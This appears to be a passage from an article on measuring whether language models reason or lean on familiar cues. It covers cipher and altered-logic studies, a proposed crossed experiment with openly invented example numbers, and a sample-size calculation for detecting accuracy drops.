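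On harder problems, o1-preview again did better with the common version of a task than with the rare one. When every word in a list began with "i", it sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ordinary sentences about equally well whether the letters were shifted by 13 places or 12, but on less likely sentences it did better with 13, the more common shift. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. More reasoning therefore reduced the effect of familiarity but did not remove it.

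For models that now get nearly everything right, the length of the reasoning may be a better measure of a task's familiarity than the score. When o1-preview had to form a word from the first letters of a list of words, a common task, it scored 100%. It scored 99.9% with the second letters, a rare task, but used far more tokens.

Shift ciphers have become too easy for this test, at least with single words. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on seven-letter words with all 25 shifts. GPT-4o scored 79.5% when told to think step by step, and the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 98.4% with high reasoning effort. The test had 625 words, so o3-mini missed ten. Even if all ten were among the 550 words with uncommon shifts, it would still have decoded 98.2% of those.

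The same model scored 24.6% with a different prompt that asked it to choose a strategy first. Chen and colleagues attribute such drops to answers in the wrong format. A reader who saw only the scores might have taken the drop for a failure of reasoning.

### Changing the logic as well as the words

As the horses puzzle showed, a model that keeps its answer when a puzzle is reworded proves little unless it also changes its answer when the logic changes. Suppose a test contains 100 puzzles, each in three versions: the original, a rewording with the same answer, and a slightly changed puzzle with a new answer. A program that has memorised the 100 original answers and repeats them whatever the wording would score 100% on the first two versions and 0% on the third.

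The opposite test, in which every edit changes the correct answer, is not enough either, because a program that gave a different answer after every edit would look sensitive to logic. The simplest remedy is to credit a model only for puzzles it gets right in all three versions.

Some studies include both kinds of change, as Thatikonda and colleagues did with single edits to logic problems. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) added irrelevant sentences to problems, negated premises so that they contradicted common sense, and also combined the two.

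Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, separated familiar symbols from their usual meanings. They gave models short programs and exact rules for running them. In one version, the plus sign meant subtraction and the minus sign meant addition. In another, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the usual symbols, but the operations stayed the same.

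A model that has trouble only with new symbols should do worse with the ancient letters. A model that gives familiar symbols their usual meanings regardless of the rules should do worse when plus means minus, and its wrong answers should match ordinary arithmetic. Across 11 models, accuracy of up to 90% under the usual rules fell by as much as 40 to 60 points. But this range covers more complex programs as well as new rules, so part of the drop reflects the programs' difficulty. The ancient letters also made the programs longer, with a typical short program taking 142 tokens instead of 81.

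### A crossed experiment

A fuller experiment would cross two changes, so that every puzzle appears in familiar and unfamiliar wording, and with its original answer and a new one. The horses puzzle could look like this:

| | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Find the fastest three of 25 horses, racing five at a time with no stopwatch: seven races | The same, but with a stopwatch: five races |
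| Unfamiliar wording | Find the hottest three of 25 sauces, with a taster who can only rank five at a sitting: seven sittings | The same, but with a meter that measures the exact heat of five sauces at a sitting: five sittings |

With a stopwatch, each horse needs to run only once, because times from different races can be compared. With the meter, each sauce likewise needs to be tested only once. Both rows therefore have the same logic and answers.

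If the model relies on cues, the unfamiliar wording about sauces should lower its score when the original answer is right and raise it when the right answer is new. If the wording only makes the puzzle harder to read, it should lower the score in both cases. The stopwatch makes this puzzle easier, so the experiment should also include puzzles where the new answer is harder to find.

Several other controls are needed:

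- The model answers every version several times, which gives a noise baseline for the unfamiliar and altered puzzles as well as for the originals.
- Each question has four options, including both the old and the new answer. The correct option appears equally often in each position, so always choosing the same one earns only 25%.
- A comprehension check asks, for example, whether times from different races can be compared.
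- People who haven't seen any model's answers remove the unclear puzzles.
- Another group of people solves the puzzles, with each person seeing only one version of each. Half of them study the famous puzzles and their answers beforehand, so that they also have an old answer to suppress.

The numbers below are invented. They show the accuracy, in percent, that we would expect if each explanation were the only cause. The last column shows how many percentage points people lose on the unfamiliar wording with the unclear puzzles still included.

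| Explanation | Familiar, original answer | Unfamiliar, original answer | Familiar, new answer | Unfamiliar, new answer | Unfamiliar, unclear puzzles removed | People's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | 95 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Random slips | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Harder wording | 95 | 75 | 95 | 75 | 75 | 20 |
| Blurred meaning | 95 | 75 | 95 | 75 | 95 | 20 |
| Words that trigger reasoning | 95 | 75 | 95 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

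Changing the wording and the answer both separately and together can identify reliance on cues, because only a model that relies on cues would score lower with the familiar wording when the answer is new. This test can't separate the last three explanations (blurred meaning, harder wording, and words that trigger reasoning), because they predict the same scores for all four combinations of wording and answer. Removing the unclear puzzles identifies blurred meaning, and comparing the models with the human group helps separate harder wording from words that trigger reasoning.

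The human comparison is the weakest part, since a sentence that is easy for people may be hard for a model. Asking the model to reason for longer wouldn't separate the explanations, because it should help under either one. A better control would start the model's answer with a word like "Okay", which doesn't help solve the puzzle. If this removed the drop in performance, the model probably had a method for solving the puzzle that the unfamiliar wording failed to trigger.

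Real models will probably both reason and follow cues. Suppose a model reasons well on 60% of the puzzles, scoring 95% on them whatever the wording, and relies on cues for the other 40%. Under the invented numbers, unfamiliar wording would lower its overall score from 95% to 67% when the answer is the original one, and raise it from 59% to 67% when the answer is new. The crossed design would still reveal the model's reliance on cues, even though it solves most of the puzzles by reasoning.

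### How many puzzles the experiment needs

Small experiments can easily miss a real drop. Suppose that 10% of matched pairs flip, with 7.5% going from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls by five points. For McNemar's test at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting this drop is approximately

*n* = (1.96 × √*p* + 0.84 × √(*p* − *d*²))² / *d*²

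Here *p* is the share of pairs that flip, 0.10, and *d* is the drop in accuracy, 0.05. The result is

*n* = (1.96 × 0.316 + 0.84 × 0.312)² / 0.0025 ≈ 310

About 31 of the 310 pairs would flip, 23 from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. With 100 pairs, as in the experiment that replaced celebrities' names, the chance of detecting the same drop in accuracy is about 35%.

Noise in the model's answers increases the number of pairs needed. If 20% of pairs flip and accuracy still falls by five points, the experiment needs about 625 pairs. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise, but it doesn't replace testing more puzzles. The crossed design also has to compare two drops, each with its own uncertainty. Detecting a five-point difference between them takes roughly twice as many puzzles as detecting a single five-point drop, or about 620.

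There may not be many famous puzzles to test. *Phantom Recall* started from 25, and the collection with the chameleons has 97 altered ones. Researchers could instead make puzzles familiar by training a model on them, as Xie, Huang and colleagues did with knights and knaves. A program could generate thousands of puzzles and randomly choose which ones the model trains on, so that the familiar and unfamiliar puzzles would be equally hard on average. This only works with models that researchers can train, and the training may teach the model how to solve the puzzles as well as what their answers are.
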